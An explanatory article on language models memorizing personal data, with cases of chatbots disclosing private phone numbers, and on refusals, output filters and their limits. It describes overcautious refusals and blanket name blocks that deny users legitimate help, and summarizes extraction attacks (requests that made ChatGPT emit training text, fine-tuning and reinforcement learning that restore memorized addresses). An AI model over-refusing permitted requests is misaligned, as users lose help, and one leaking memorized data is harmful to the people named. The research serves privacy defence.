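# Training-time privacy guarantees and output refusals for personal data memorized by language models

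## How personal data enters a language model and comes out again

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numerical settings, to fit text that comes mostly from the web. Some of that text is personal data, or information about an identifiable person, such as a name with a phone number, address or diagnosis. The finished model can reproduce part of this data. Developers can reduce what the model retains from training by removing repeated passages (deduplication), deleting personal details (scrubbing) or mathematically limiting the influence of any one record (differential privacy). They can also control what reaches the user by having the model decline to answer (refusals) or having a separate program check its text (output filters).

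In August 2026, a customer of an online pharmacy wrote on WhatsApp to a 39-year-old Spanish engineer to demand a refund. The engineer, identified only as Fernando in *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), had no connection to the pharmacy. The customer sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his private number as the pharmacy's contact. Another woman, whose message showed her name and photograph, asked him for prices for a gynaecological laser treatment. Other people contacted him about a used mountain bike, a car wash and an order of mangoes in Toledo. By October, Fernando had counted at least eight such calls and messages. When he could trace the source, it was usually Gemini Flash. In one case it was ChatGPT, which had given his number to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

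Eileen Guo had described similar cases in *MIT Technology Review* on 13 May 2026. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) recounts one of them, in which a software developer in Israel got customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out the developer's number. Guo's article also covered continuing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's notice *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

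### Three causes that look alike to the victim

People who get calls because a chatbot gave out their phone number can't tell from the calls how the number got into the chatbot's answer. The model may have memorized it from training text, or the chatbot may have searched the web while composing the answer and copied the number from a page. The model may also have generated digits in the format of a phone number that happened to match a real one.

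In Novak's own case, ChatGPT seems to have found the personal data through a web search. When asked for Novak's phone number, it gave a real one that the journalist had stopped using a few years earlier, along with an old address. Both seem to have come from a PDF of a public-records request that Novak made in 2016. When asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave the number of a different Matt Novak. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Novak's private number. The PDF could also have been in ChatGPT's training text, so even here the evidence for a web search is circumstantial.

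In Fernando's case, the cause remains undetermined, according to *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026). Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants are picking up a number that some web pages link to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, thinks the models may have generated the number without any business record of it, because language models produce some digit combinations more often than others. Google also suggested a hallucination, meaning false output that a model presents as fact, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026). An ordinary web search for the number found nothing.

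None of the three explanations fits the evidence well. The empty search is evidence against live retrieval, though an assistant may draw on pages that a public search does not show. An old listing would more easily explain one wrong business than a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. Pure invention would not easily explain why two companies' products gave the same number, and uneven digits only partly account for the match. The remedy depends on the cause, because cleaner training text would help Fernando only if the models had memorized his number, not if they found it through a web search or invented it by chance.

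### Where memorization happens in training

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed it enormous amounts of text, split into tokens (short words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. If a web page has a name followed by a phone number, training makes those digits more probable after that name, through the same mechanism that teaches the model grammar. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant, and it learns to refuse requests. They fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks score well.

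Most of the personal data enters in pretraining. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens, contains 12.6 million email addresses and about 300,000 North American phone numbers. The estimate comes from running pattern detectors over the Pile and correcting the counts by checking a sample by hand. Models can also memorize fine-tuning data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that code-writing models retained most of the passages they had memorized during fine-tuning after later reinforcement learning, but memorized little of the reinforcement-learning data itself.

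### Memorization and extraction

Memorization is a model's retention of particular training text, so that it can reproduce that text exactly or nearly so. Extraction is getting memorized text out, by querying the model or by using its weights. Both definitions come down to probabilities. If a prompt *p* precedes a continuation *y* of ℓ tokens, the probability that the model generates the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

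$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

The probability of generating a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly when each token becomes slightly less likely. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 99% will produce a particular 50-token passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 190 attempts.

How much memorized text a test finds depends heavily on the prompt. Researchers call text discoverably memorized if the model completes it when given the true preceding words from the training document. They call it extractable if someone without the training data could write a prompt that produces it. A researcher with the original web page can enter everything that came before a phone number, which a stranger usually can't do. Some openings are easy to guess, though, and Xiong and colleagues cite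 evidence that email headers and the beginnings of documents work well as prompts.

In a common form of the test for recent models, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50, roughly 35 to 40 English words. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) includes a run of this test with ten attempts per prompt. The language model Comma reproduced the true continuation in 2.15% of all attempts, and at least once for 3.1% of the prompts. When it reproduced a passage at all, it did so in about seven of the ten attempts on average.

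The format of the prompt also affects the memorization score. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), measured memorization dropped sharply when testers put a marker for the start of the assistant's turn between the opening words and the continuation, as a chat product does. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a low score in chat format is only weak evidence that the model retains little.

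A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorized it, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of the open model OLMo 2 32B with similar passages that the model could not have seen. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. They propose scoring the unseen passages first, setting a threshold that few of them reach, and claiming memorization only for training text that scores above it. Training text that scores below the threshold may still be memorized, but this test cannot show it.

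*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) addresses the same problem by dividing the probability of a continuation after its true opening by its probability without that opening. Famous places and politicians score low because a model readily produces their names even without the opening. The high-scoring sequences had very few web search results, as one would also expect of text about private individuals.

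Phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens, so the standard test does not measure them directly. To test them, Subramani and colleagues took 483 hand-checked pieces of personal information from the Pile and gave models from the Pythia family, which had trained on the Pile, up to 80 of the tokens that came before each one. The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. It got nearly 20% of the email addresses right but only about 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, depending on the format. The phone number percentages are rough because they represent only six correct numbers out of 142. Pythia is also small by current standards, and the experiment is hard to repeat on leading models because their developers mostly keep the training data secret.

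### What makes a passage more likely to stick

Developers can do more about repetition than about any other cause of memorization. Xiong and colleagues report that models seldom memorize passages that occur rarely in the training data, and that as passages become more common, the memorization rate climbs faster than the number of copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also found that a passage had to recur a non-trivial number of times before the model memorized it. A phone number that dozens of business directories have copied from one another is therefore much more exposed than one on a single obscure page. But the number on the obscure page is not guaranteed to be safe. Models tend to forget what they saw early in training and retain what came late, and some research in the survey found that they memorize even rare text towards the end.

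Larger models memorize more. In the Pythia experiment, the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of the items, a fifth of the largest model's rate. Email addresses account for much of the increase with size. Phone numbers show no clear trend, but the models reproduced so few of them that a trend would have been hard to detect.

The chance of reproduction also depends on the length of the context, meaning the text in front of the passage. Longer contexts taken from the original text narrow down what can come next, and Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which the chance of exact reproduction rose by orders of magnitude as sequences grew from 50 to 950 tokens. Short contexts can still lead to partial leaks. With only 10 preceding tokens, the personal details generated by the largest Pythia model had an average similarity of 0.34 to the true string, where 1 is an exact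 match. Even an incomplete answer can reveal personal information, and the models produced the correct area code about five times as often as the whole phone number.

Extra context can make a model more or less likely to reproduce memorized text, depending on what is added. In one example from *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, the open model Falcon-7B-Instruct had memorized a page from an online Yellow Pages directory. Given only the page's opening, the model had about one chance in 6,000 of continuing it exactly for 32 tokens. Adding retrieved text to the context lowered the chance to about one in 77 billion.

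### Four kinds of people who might obtain the data

What a protection is worth depends on who is trying to get the data and what access they have.

An ordinary user, such as the pharmacy customer, asks a chatbot a question in good faith and takes the first answer. This user does not have the original web page and is not trying to get around the model's safeguards, so the model outputs a memorized number only if it is a likely reply to a normal question. Tests that prompt the model with the words that preceded the number in its training data will usually overstate the risk of this happening.

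A persistent querier has the same access but wants the data, and is willing to reword the request, guess at the original document's wording and try many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance. Randomness in the model's answers also helps the querier. Xiong and colleagues cite a finding that random sampling nearly doubles the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding. The querier must still pick out the right number from the wrong ones.

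Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples without giving them the weights. These customers can change the behaviour that post-training put in place, while people who can only prompt the model are limited to choosing their words. Fine-tuning can also expose memorized data. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack called the Janus Interface, in which targeted fine-tuning made a model leak more of the sensitive information from its pretraining data.

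Anyone who holds a model's weights, whether by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one, has the most freedom. They can run the model without the developer's output filter or query limits, leave out the chat markers, fine-tune it, and read the exact probability of every token. For Llama 3.1 70B on books, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token continuation could count as memorized at probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. Nobody could sample from the model often enough to see such a passage. They therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both demonstrably memorized and nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. Someone with the weights can test for memorization without generating the text, but they need a candidate text to test. Probabilities this small are therefore useful for confirming a suspicion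 about a particular text, but much less useful for finding an unknown phone number.

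## How refusals and output filters withhold personal data

A developer writes rules about what the model should withhold, trains the model to follow them, and runs separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes. These protections determine whether a user sees a phone number the model has memorized, but someone who has the model's weights can bypass most of them.

### Written rules

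OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition prohibits them from giving out people's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online" (OpenAI, 2025). What counts as private depends partly on context, so a model should give out a public official's office number but not a personal one. OpenAI also wanted the model to cite a source, where possible, for any personal data it provides. The rule applies at "root" level, so neither users nor the companies building on the model can switch it off.

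On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Privacy is not one of the five, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous edition and found that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" and less on physical harm.

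The new edition also has guidance on information a model gets from earlier conversations, saved memories, files and tools. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asks for "contextual integrity", which means that information that belongs in a private reply to the user may be out of place in an email or a Slack message. In OpenAI's example, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues. The model also shouldn't claim to have deleted or forgotten something without confirmation that it has done so.

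Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems to have this problem. A harder case would be a plumber who works alone and uses the same mobile number for customers and family.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its model, Claude. A commentary from the University of Oxford (2026) counts privacy among the constitution's ethical standards that overlap with human rights. A separate usage policy binds Anthropic's customers. The version dated 12 November 2026 forbids them to violate privacy rights, for instance by "sharing personal information without consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that the new version is partly based on surveillance misuse the company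 observed over the past year. A usage policy can't stop a particular reply, but it gives the company grounds to act against a customer who compiles files on private people.

OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. ChatGPT gave out the journalist Matt Novak's old phone number and address in 2026, after OpenAI had published its rule against answering requests for such information.

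### Training a model to refuse

Developers need examples to turn written rules into model behaviour. The first draft of OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) was meant to guide researchers and data labelers in creating data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that adjusts a model using people's judgements of its replies.

The usual procedure starts with demonstrations. People write good replies to sample requests, including refusals, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. The model then writes two replies, *a* and *b*, to the same request *x*, and a labeler marks the better one. From many such choices, a second network called a reward model learns to give each reply a score *r*, so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply a labeler would prefer:

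$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

If a reward model scores a refusal two points higher than a reply that discloses a home address, it predicts that labelers would choose the refusal 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. This changes how the model responds to requests but can leave memorized data in place.

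The examples must teach the model when to answer as well as when to refuse. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI wants the model to give the office contact details when a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email. If the user asks for the mayor's personal mobile number instead, the model should decline and offer to help through official channels. If a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, the model should list them with their contact details, because the agents advertise them.

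Another user wants to propose a business partnership and asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme. OpenAI wants the model to withhold the private details, even if they have leaked online, and suggest another way to make the proposal. But if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names, class years and phone numbers as a spreadsheet, the model should comply. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the numbers.

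These examples would have done little to protect Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose number Gemini gave out as a pharmacy's. The customer asked for a business's contact details, which a model should provide, so nothing in the wording would trigger a refusal. The model would have needed some way to find out that the number belonged to someone else. OpenAI's preference for citations addresses this problem better than refusal training does, because a model that has to cite a page listing the number as the pharmacy's can leave the number out if it finds no such page.

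### Classifiers on requests and replies

Developers can also run classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into categories. One classifier estimates the probability that the user's request seeks private information. A second can check the reply for home addresses, diagnoses or identity numbers before the user sees it. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks or edits anything that scores above it.

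A classifier with a low blocking threshold catches more disclosures but also stops more harmless conversations. Suppose one request in a thousand is for private data, and a classifier catches 95% of those requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests would be harmless. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmful requests are rare.

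Reply checks have a similar problem with phone numbers. A simple pattern detector can find nearly every phone number in a reply, but a pharmacy's number has the same format as a private person's. The system needs the surrounding text or a reliable directory to tell them apart. Even then, a sentence that confidently presents Fernando's number as the pharmacy's looks like a correct answer.

Systems outside the model can also use evidence from many conversations. OpenAI says it may block specific requests and watch for unusual activity, partly because the model often lacks the context to detect misuse. Such evidence is most useful against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a number, cutting the user off after 50 attempts instead of 1,000 reduces the chance of success from 63% to about 5%, though a person with several accounts can start again.

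### Comparing the output with the training text

A developer who has the training data can check directly whether a model is copying from it. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues, 2022) presents memory-free decoding, a filter that does this while the model is writing.

Before the model goes into use, the developer picks a sequence length of *n* tokens and goes through the training text, recording every run of *n* consecutive tokens. The filter then works at each step of the reply:

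1. The model proposes a next token.
2. The filter joins that token to the previous *n* − 1 tokens and looks up the resulting sequence.
3. If the sequence occurs in the training text, the filter forbids the token and the model has to choose another.
4. If it does not occur there, the token goes into the reply and the process moves on to the next one.

Searching the whole training set at every step would be far too slow, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each training sequence, several hash functions (formulas that turn any input into a seemingly random number) pick positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look up a new sequence, the program calculates its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is certainly not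 in the set. If they are all 1, it is probably in the set, but other sequences may have set the same bits.

A Bloom filter can therefore forbid a harmless token, but it never misses a stored sequence. With *N* stored sequences and a false-alarm rate *p*, the most compact version needs

$$m = \frac{N \log_2(1/p)}{\ln 2}$$

bits. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that is about 9.6 bits per sequence, however long the sequences are. For the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, the filter would need at most about 460 gigabytes.

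This filter prevents every exact copy of *n* tokens or more, but Ippolito and colleagues found that the models still leaked training data through near-copies that the filter did not match. Small changes to the style of a prompt could bypass the filter, and in some cases the original prompt worked unchanged. Blocking one token leaves the rest of the passage in the weights, so the model can output a different punctuation mark or spelling and then continue with the memorized text.

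Missing near-copies is a serious weakness in a filter for personal data, because a phone number with hyphens reaches the same person as one with spaces. Short items can also get through unchanged. Suppose a filter blocks every four-word sequence that appears in the training text, and one training page contains the sentence "You can reach Ana Ruiz on 555 0142". The filter will block "555" after "Ana Ruiz on". But if the model writes "Her number is 555 0142", no four-word sequence matches the page, and the whole number appears.

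Blocking shorter sequences would close this gap, but it would also block many ordinary phrases, because almost every common run of two or three words occurs somewhere in a large training set. The filter also treats all training text alike, so it would block a mayor's published office number under the same conditions as a private mobile number.

### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that typing it anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also failed. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reproduces a list of such names that users compiled, which also included Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

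An Ars Technica article preserved in the AI Incident Database traced the errors to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule written into the software. The language model could still produce the names. Willison (2024) pointed out that the problem affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps and not the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

Hood's name was probably the first on the list. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case, according to TechSpot. He threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, and about a month later a Techdirt reader commented that ChatGPT failed on his name. The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told reporters that the legal risk of false statements might explain some of them, according to Deccan Herald. Erasure requests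 under data protection law are another possible reason.

No one outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer the filter was for. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It removed that filter, but the other five stayed in place.

A block on a name affects everyone who has it. A teacher could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a pupil who shared the name of the CNBC news anchor David Faber. Blocking Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from falsely accusing him of bribery, but also from accurately explaining that he had exposed the bribery. The error message was conspicuous, so people could find blocked names by trying them, which drew attention to the people the filter was supposed to protect.

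### Information that was never in the training data

The claim in the Hood case was invented, so OpenAI could not have fixed it by removing a passage from the training text. Editing the training text also doesn't stop a chatbot from disclosing information it finds while answering. If ChatGPT found Novak's old number through a web search, as seems likely, removing the number from the training data would not have prevented the disclosure, but a refusal or a check on the reply could have.

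A model can also infer private facts that nobody has written down. It might work out from a person's public posts which neighbourhood they live in or whether they are ill. Each post may be harmless on its own, leaving a scrubbing program nothing to delete. Only a control on the model's behaviour or output can stop it from revealing such inferences.

Refusals and output filters can also depend on the purpose of a request and who will read the reply. A pregnant user may want the model to remember her pregnancy when she asks about medication, but to leave it out of an email to her colleagues. Deleting the fact would keep it out of the email but could harm her when she asks about medication. Developers using pretraining methods have a cruder choice, because they must decide what to remove or limit before anyone has asked a question.

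Output filters are also quick to update. A developer can add a name to a block list or change a classifier's threshold in a day, for all users of a hosted product. Removing a person's data from the pretraining text has no effect on a model already trained on it.

### Refusing too much

Cautious refusals make it harder for people with legitimate questions to get answers. Someone who wants to complain to a mayor, hire an estate agent or check a public official's record needs information about a named person, and a model that has learned to associate names and phone numbers with refusal may refuse all these requests.

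OpenAI's examples suggest that it takes this failure seriously. Under the privacy rule in the 2025 Spec, it lists four replies as violations, and three of them are needless refusals. In one, a user asks for the mayor's office number, and the model replies that it can't share private information even about public figures. In another, the model flatly refuses the Acme request. The user did ask for credit card details, but OpenAI still rejects the refusal because the model could have helped with the business proposal. The alumni directory example, which comes under a different rule, also lists a refusal as a violation.

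Written examples can correct this only if developers reward the helpful answer as consistently as they punish the disclosure. They may choose not to, because a leaked number can bring complaints, press coverage or a lawsuit, while a user who gets an unnecessary refusal will usually look elsewhere. The name blocks are an extreme case of that incentive. OpenAI accepted a product that failed on any mention of Brian Hood to be certain that it would not repeat one false claim about him.

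## Why refusals leave memorized data in the model

If a model never gives out a certain phone number, the number may be absent (training left no trace of it in the weights) or latent (the model has memorized it but hardly ever produces it in ordinary use). Refusal training can make memorized data latent, but it isn't designed to remove the data from the weights.

Suppose a model must supply the last four digits of a phone number. If it has retained nothing about the number, the true ending should be about as probable as any other, at 1 in 10,000. If some prompt raises that probability to 1 in 100, the model has retained something, even though it will still be wrong 99 times out of 100. Data is absent only if no prompt gives the true ending such an advantage. Nobody can try every prompt, so testing can't prove that data is absent, though it can show that data is latent. Unlearning, the attempt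 to remove data from a finished model, faces the same difficulty.

Refusal training leaves data behind because of what it optimizes. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a sample refusal, the training raises

$$\log q(\text{refusal} \mid \text{request})$$

where *q* is the probability that the model assigns. Memorization concerns a different probability, that of the phone number after the text that preceded it on the web page. That probability may shift a little, because the same weights produce both, but nothing in the training pushes it down to the level of a random number.

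### What ChatGPT had memorized in 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted a range of models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia. They compared the output with nine terabytes of text from public training sets and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

On this test, only 0.02% of the tokens generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT, belonged to a match, so it appeared about 50 times more private than earlier models. A closely related OpenAI model without chat training scored at least 0.85%. Either the chat model had memorized far less than the other model, or its chat training was hiding what it had memorized.

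The researchers then found a kind of request that made the chat model abandon its usual behaviour and produce text resembling its pretraining data. With these requests, it emitted training text about 150 times as often as in the ordinary test. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text for $200 in query fees. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized personal details.

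In a follow-up test, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave the chat model the beginning of each one, and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens. It did so for 3.5% of them, compared with 75% for the sibling model. The chat model had produced all these passages shortly before, so the other 96.5% were still memorized, though this test did not elicit them. A tester who relied on the standard test would have concluded that the chat model had memorized almost nothing.

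The group told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and published after 90 days. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT then began to flag such requests as violations of its terms. In their post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers say this kind of change patches one exploit but leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. The passages were still in the model's weights, and someone could find another way to extract them.

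### Fine-tuning brings memorized text back

Fine-tuning can also bring out memorized text. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 text samples and repeated the Wikipedia test. The share of GPT-3.5's output that matched known web text rose from 0.08% to 4.27% when the samples were ordinary documents, and to 16.87% when they were passages already recovered from ChatGPT. GPT-4's share rose from 0.60% to 4.8% with ordinary documents and to 11.35% with recovered passages. The count excluded text from the fine-tuning samples, so the matches must have come from earlier training.

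Little of this was personal data. After fine-tuning, only three of GPT-3.5's outputs and two of GPT-4's contained a phone number or email address. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can undo the effect of chat training on memorized text in general, but not that a customer could easily obtain a particular person's phone number.

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained versions of GPT-2, a small older model, on emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text until they had mostly lost the ability to give people's addresses. Fine-tuning on a few real pairs of names and addresses restored much of that ability. The largest version gave the correct address for 35.19% of people not in those pairs, up from 0.11%.

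Chen and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after it lost the addresses. The patterns for name-and-address pairs had changed little in most layers, and the main disruption was in the last layer. This suggests that the later training interfered with producing an address more than it erased the link between the name and the address.

However, many Enron addresses are just the employee's name and the company's domain, so the 35% figure is probably due in large part to the model learning how Enron formed its addresses. For addresses outside Enron, fine-tuning raised the recovery rate from 0.19% to 3.71%, which is still a large relative increase.

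Fine-tuning can also bring back material that has little in common with the new examples. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that training models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families to expand plot summaries made them reproduce passages from books by authors who were not in the fine-tuning data. For Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl*, one measure of exact recall rose more than fivefold in all three.

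### Harmless questions and Enron addresses

Developers also keep training their own models, usually for purposes unrelated to personal data. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) tested whether such training could make memorized addresses easier to obtain. It used three models that had already been post-trained: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which range from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

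The researchers collected 200 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They left out any address that followed an obvious pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, to make guessing harder. They also invented 100 people with Enron addresses that did not occur in the emails, so a model that gave one of these decoy addresses could not have remembered it.

The training material was a public set of 1,052 short factual questions about obscure subjects, with answers from Wikipedia and no email addresses. A program scored each reply: 1 if it contained the correct answer, 0.1 if it did not, and 0 if it was empty. For each question the model wrote a group of replies, and the training compared every reply's score *r* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its group:

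$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes replies with a positive *A* more probable and replies with a negative *A* less probable. If one reply in eight is correct, its *A* is about +2.6 and each of the others has an *A* of about −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces a fact that the model retrieves only occasionally. Zhang and Mireshghallah suspect that this improves the model's retrieval of information it already stores, including the addresses.

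The researchers asked each model for the address of every person on the list, both before and after the training. They used five wordings, allowed ten attempts and took the best result. In a separate test, they named no one and asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

| Model | Recall of the 200 addresses | Real addresses listed without a name | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.33% → 81.20% |
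| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.88% → 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.78% → 8.78% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 31 correct addresses to 74. Its refusal rate did not change, so fewer refusals can't explain the increase. Qwen3-8B went from 1 correct address to 10. Fewer refusals might explain a little of that increase, but the share of questions it answered grew by only about 38%.

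No model produced a decoy address. When DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses freely, 82.0% were genuine before the training and 82.2% after. If the model had merely become more likely to invent addresses, that share should have fallen.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Zhang and Mireshghallah reported each model at the point in training where its recall was highest, which makes the increase look larger than it would at an arbitrary stopping point. They also left out the usual training penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, so a developer who includes it might see less change.

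The training questions were also closer to the test than the word "benign" suggests. The paper's example asks for a named person's date of birth, which is also personal data, even if it comes from Wikipedia. Answering it closely resembles supplying an email address, since both require an exact detail about a named person. It is an open question whether training on mathematics or programming would have the same effect.

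Zhang and Mireshghallah list several limitations of their study. They tested one kind of personal data in one collection of English emails, and counted only exact matches. The people whose data they tested were mostly US corporate employees. The largest model leaked most, but the three models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The Enron emails have also been public for years, and the same addresses recur in many message headers, which probably makes models more likely to have memorized them than most personal data.

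### What a release test would miss

Before releasing an updated model, a developer might count how often it refuses requests for private information and run a standard exam to check that its general ability has not fallen. DeepSeek-V3.1 would have passed the refusal check, since its score was the same before and after the update. On a 60-question sample of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, Qwen3-8B's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.89 with no downward trend. Sixty questions are too few to detect a small decline, but there was no sign of a large one.

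A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered more than nine questions in ten both before and after the training, but more of its answers were right afterward. A developer could detect this increase only by checking the answers against real addresses from the training data and repeating the check after each round of training, even when the new material is unrelated to privacy. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* recommends also testing the model as it was before chat training, and the chat model's 3.5% score in 2023 is a reason to do so.

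### Memorization or a good guess

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most of the leaks that researchers have reported were good guesses based on clues in the prompt, not memorized data. They measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt. For a prompt *p* and a target *s*, such as a phone number, the overlap is

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

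If the prompt contains a fax number that shares eight consecutive digits with a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.8. Luo and colleagues propose counting a correct answer as evidence of memorization only when the overlap is low.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each item in the training data, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. When the researchers kept only the prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

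They also gave the models a person's name and asked for their email address. About 80% of the correct answers were addresses at common public providers, mainly Gmail, and usually consisted of the person's name. When the prompt contained no name, only about 0.3% of the addresses and numbers the largest model generated were real, and many of the addresses were generic ones beginning with "info" or "service".

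The most persuasive evidence is that, as the overlap increased, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer rose in much the same way for people who were not in the training data as for people who were. Eight methods of membership inference, which use a model's behaviour to infer whether a record was in its training data, also did little better than chance.

Luo and colleagues' rule can show that a test is uninformative, but a high overlap doesn't prove that the model was guessing, because it may have memorized an address that is also easy to guess. Their models were small by current standards, and the largest reproduced nearly five times as many email addresses as the smallest. They did not study post-training or attacks that use the weights.

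The objection considerably weakens some earlier findings. It applies to most of the 35% in the Janus experiment and to the email addresses that Subramani and colleagues got from Pythia, because the original text before an address would often include the person's name.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output text that matched training data. To test whether such matches could be coincidences, they compared the training sets with news articles written after the sets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, so an exact match of 50 tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence. ChatGPT also could not have copied the text from the prompts, because they did not contain it.

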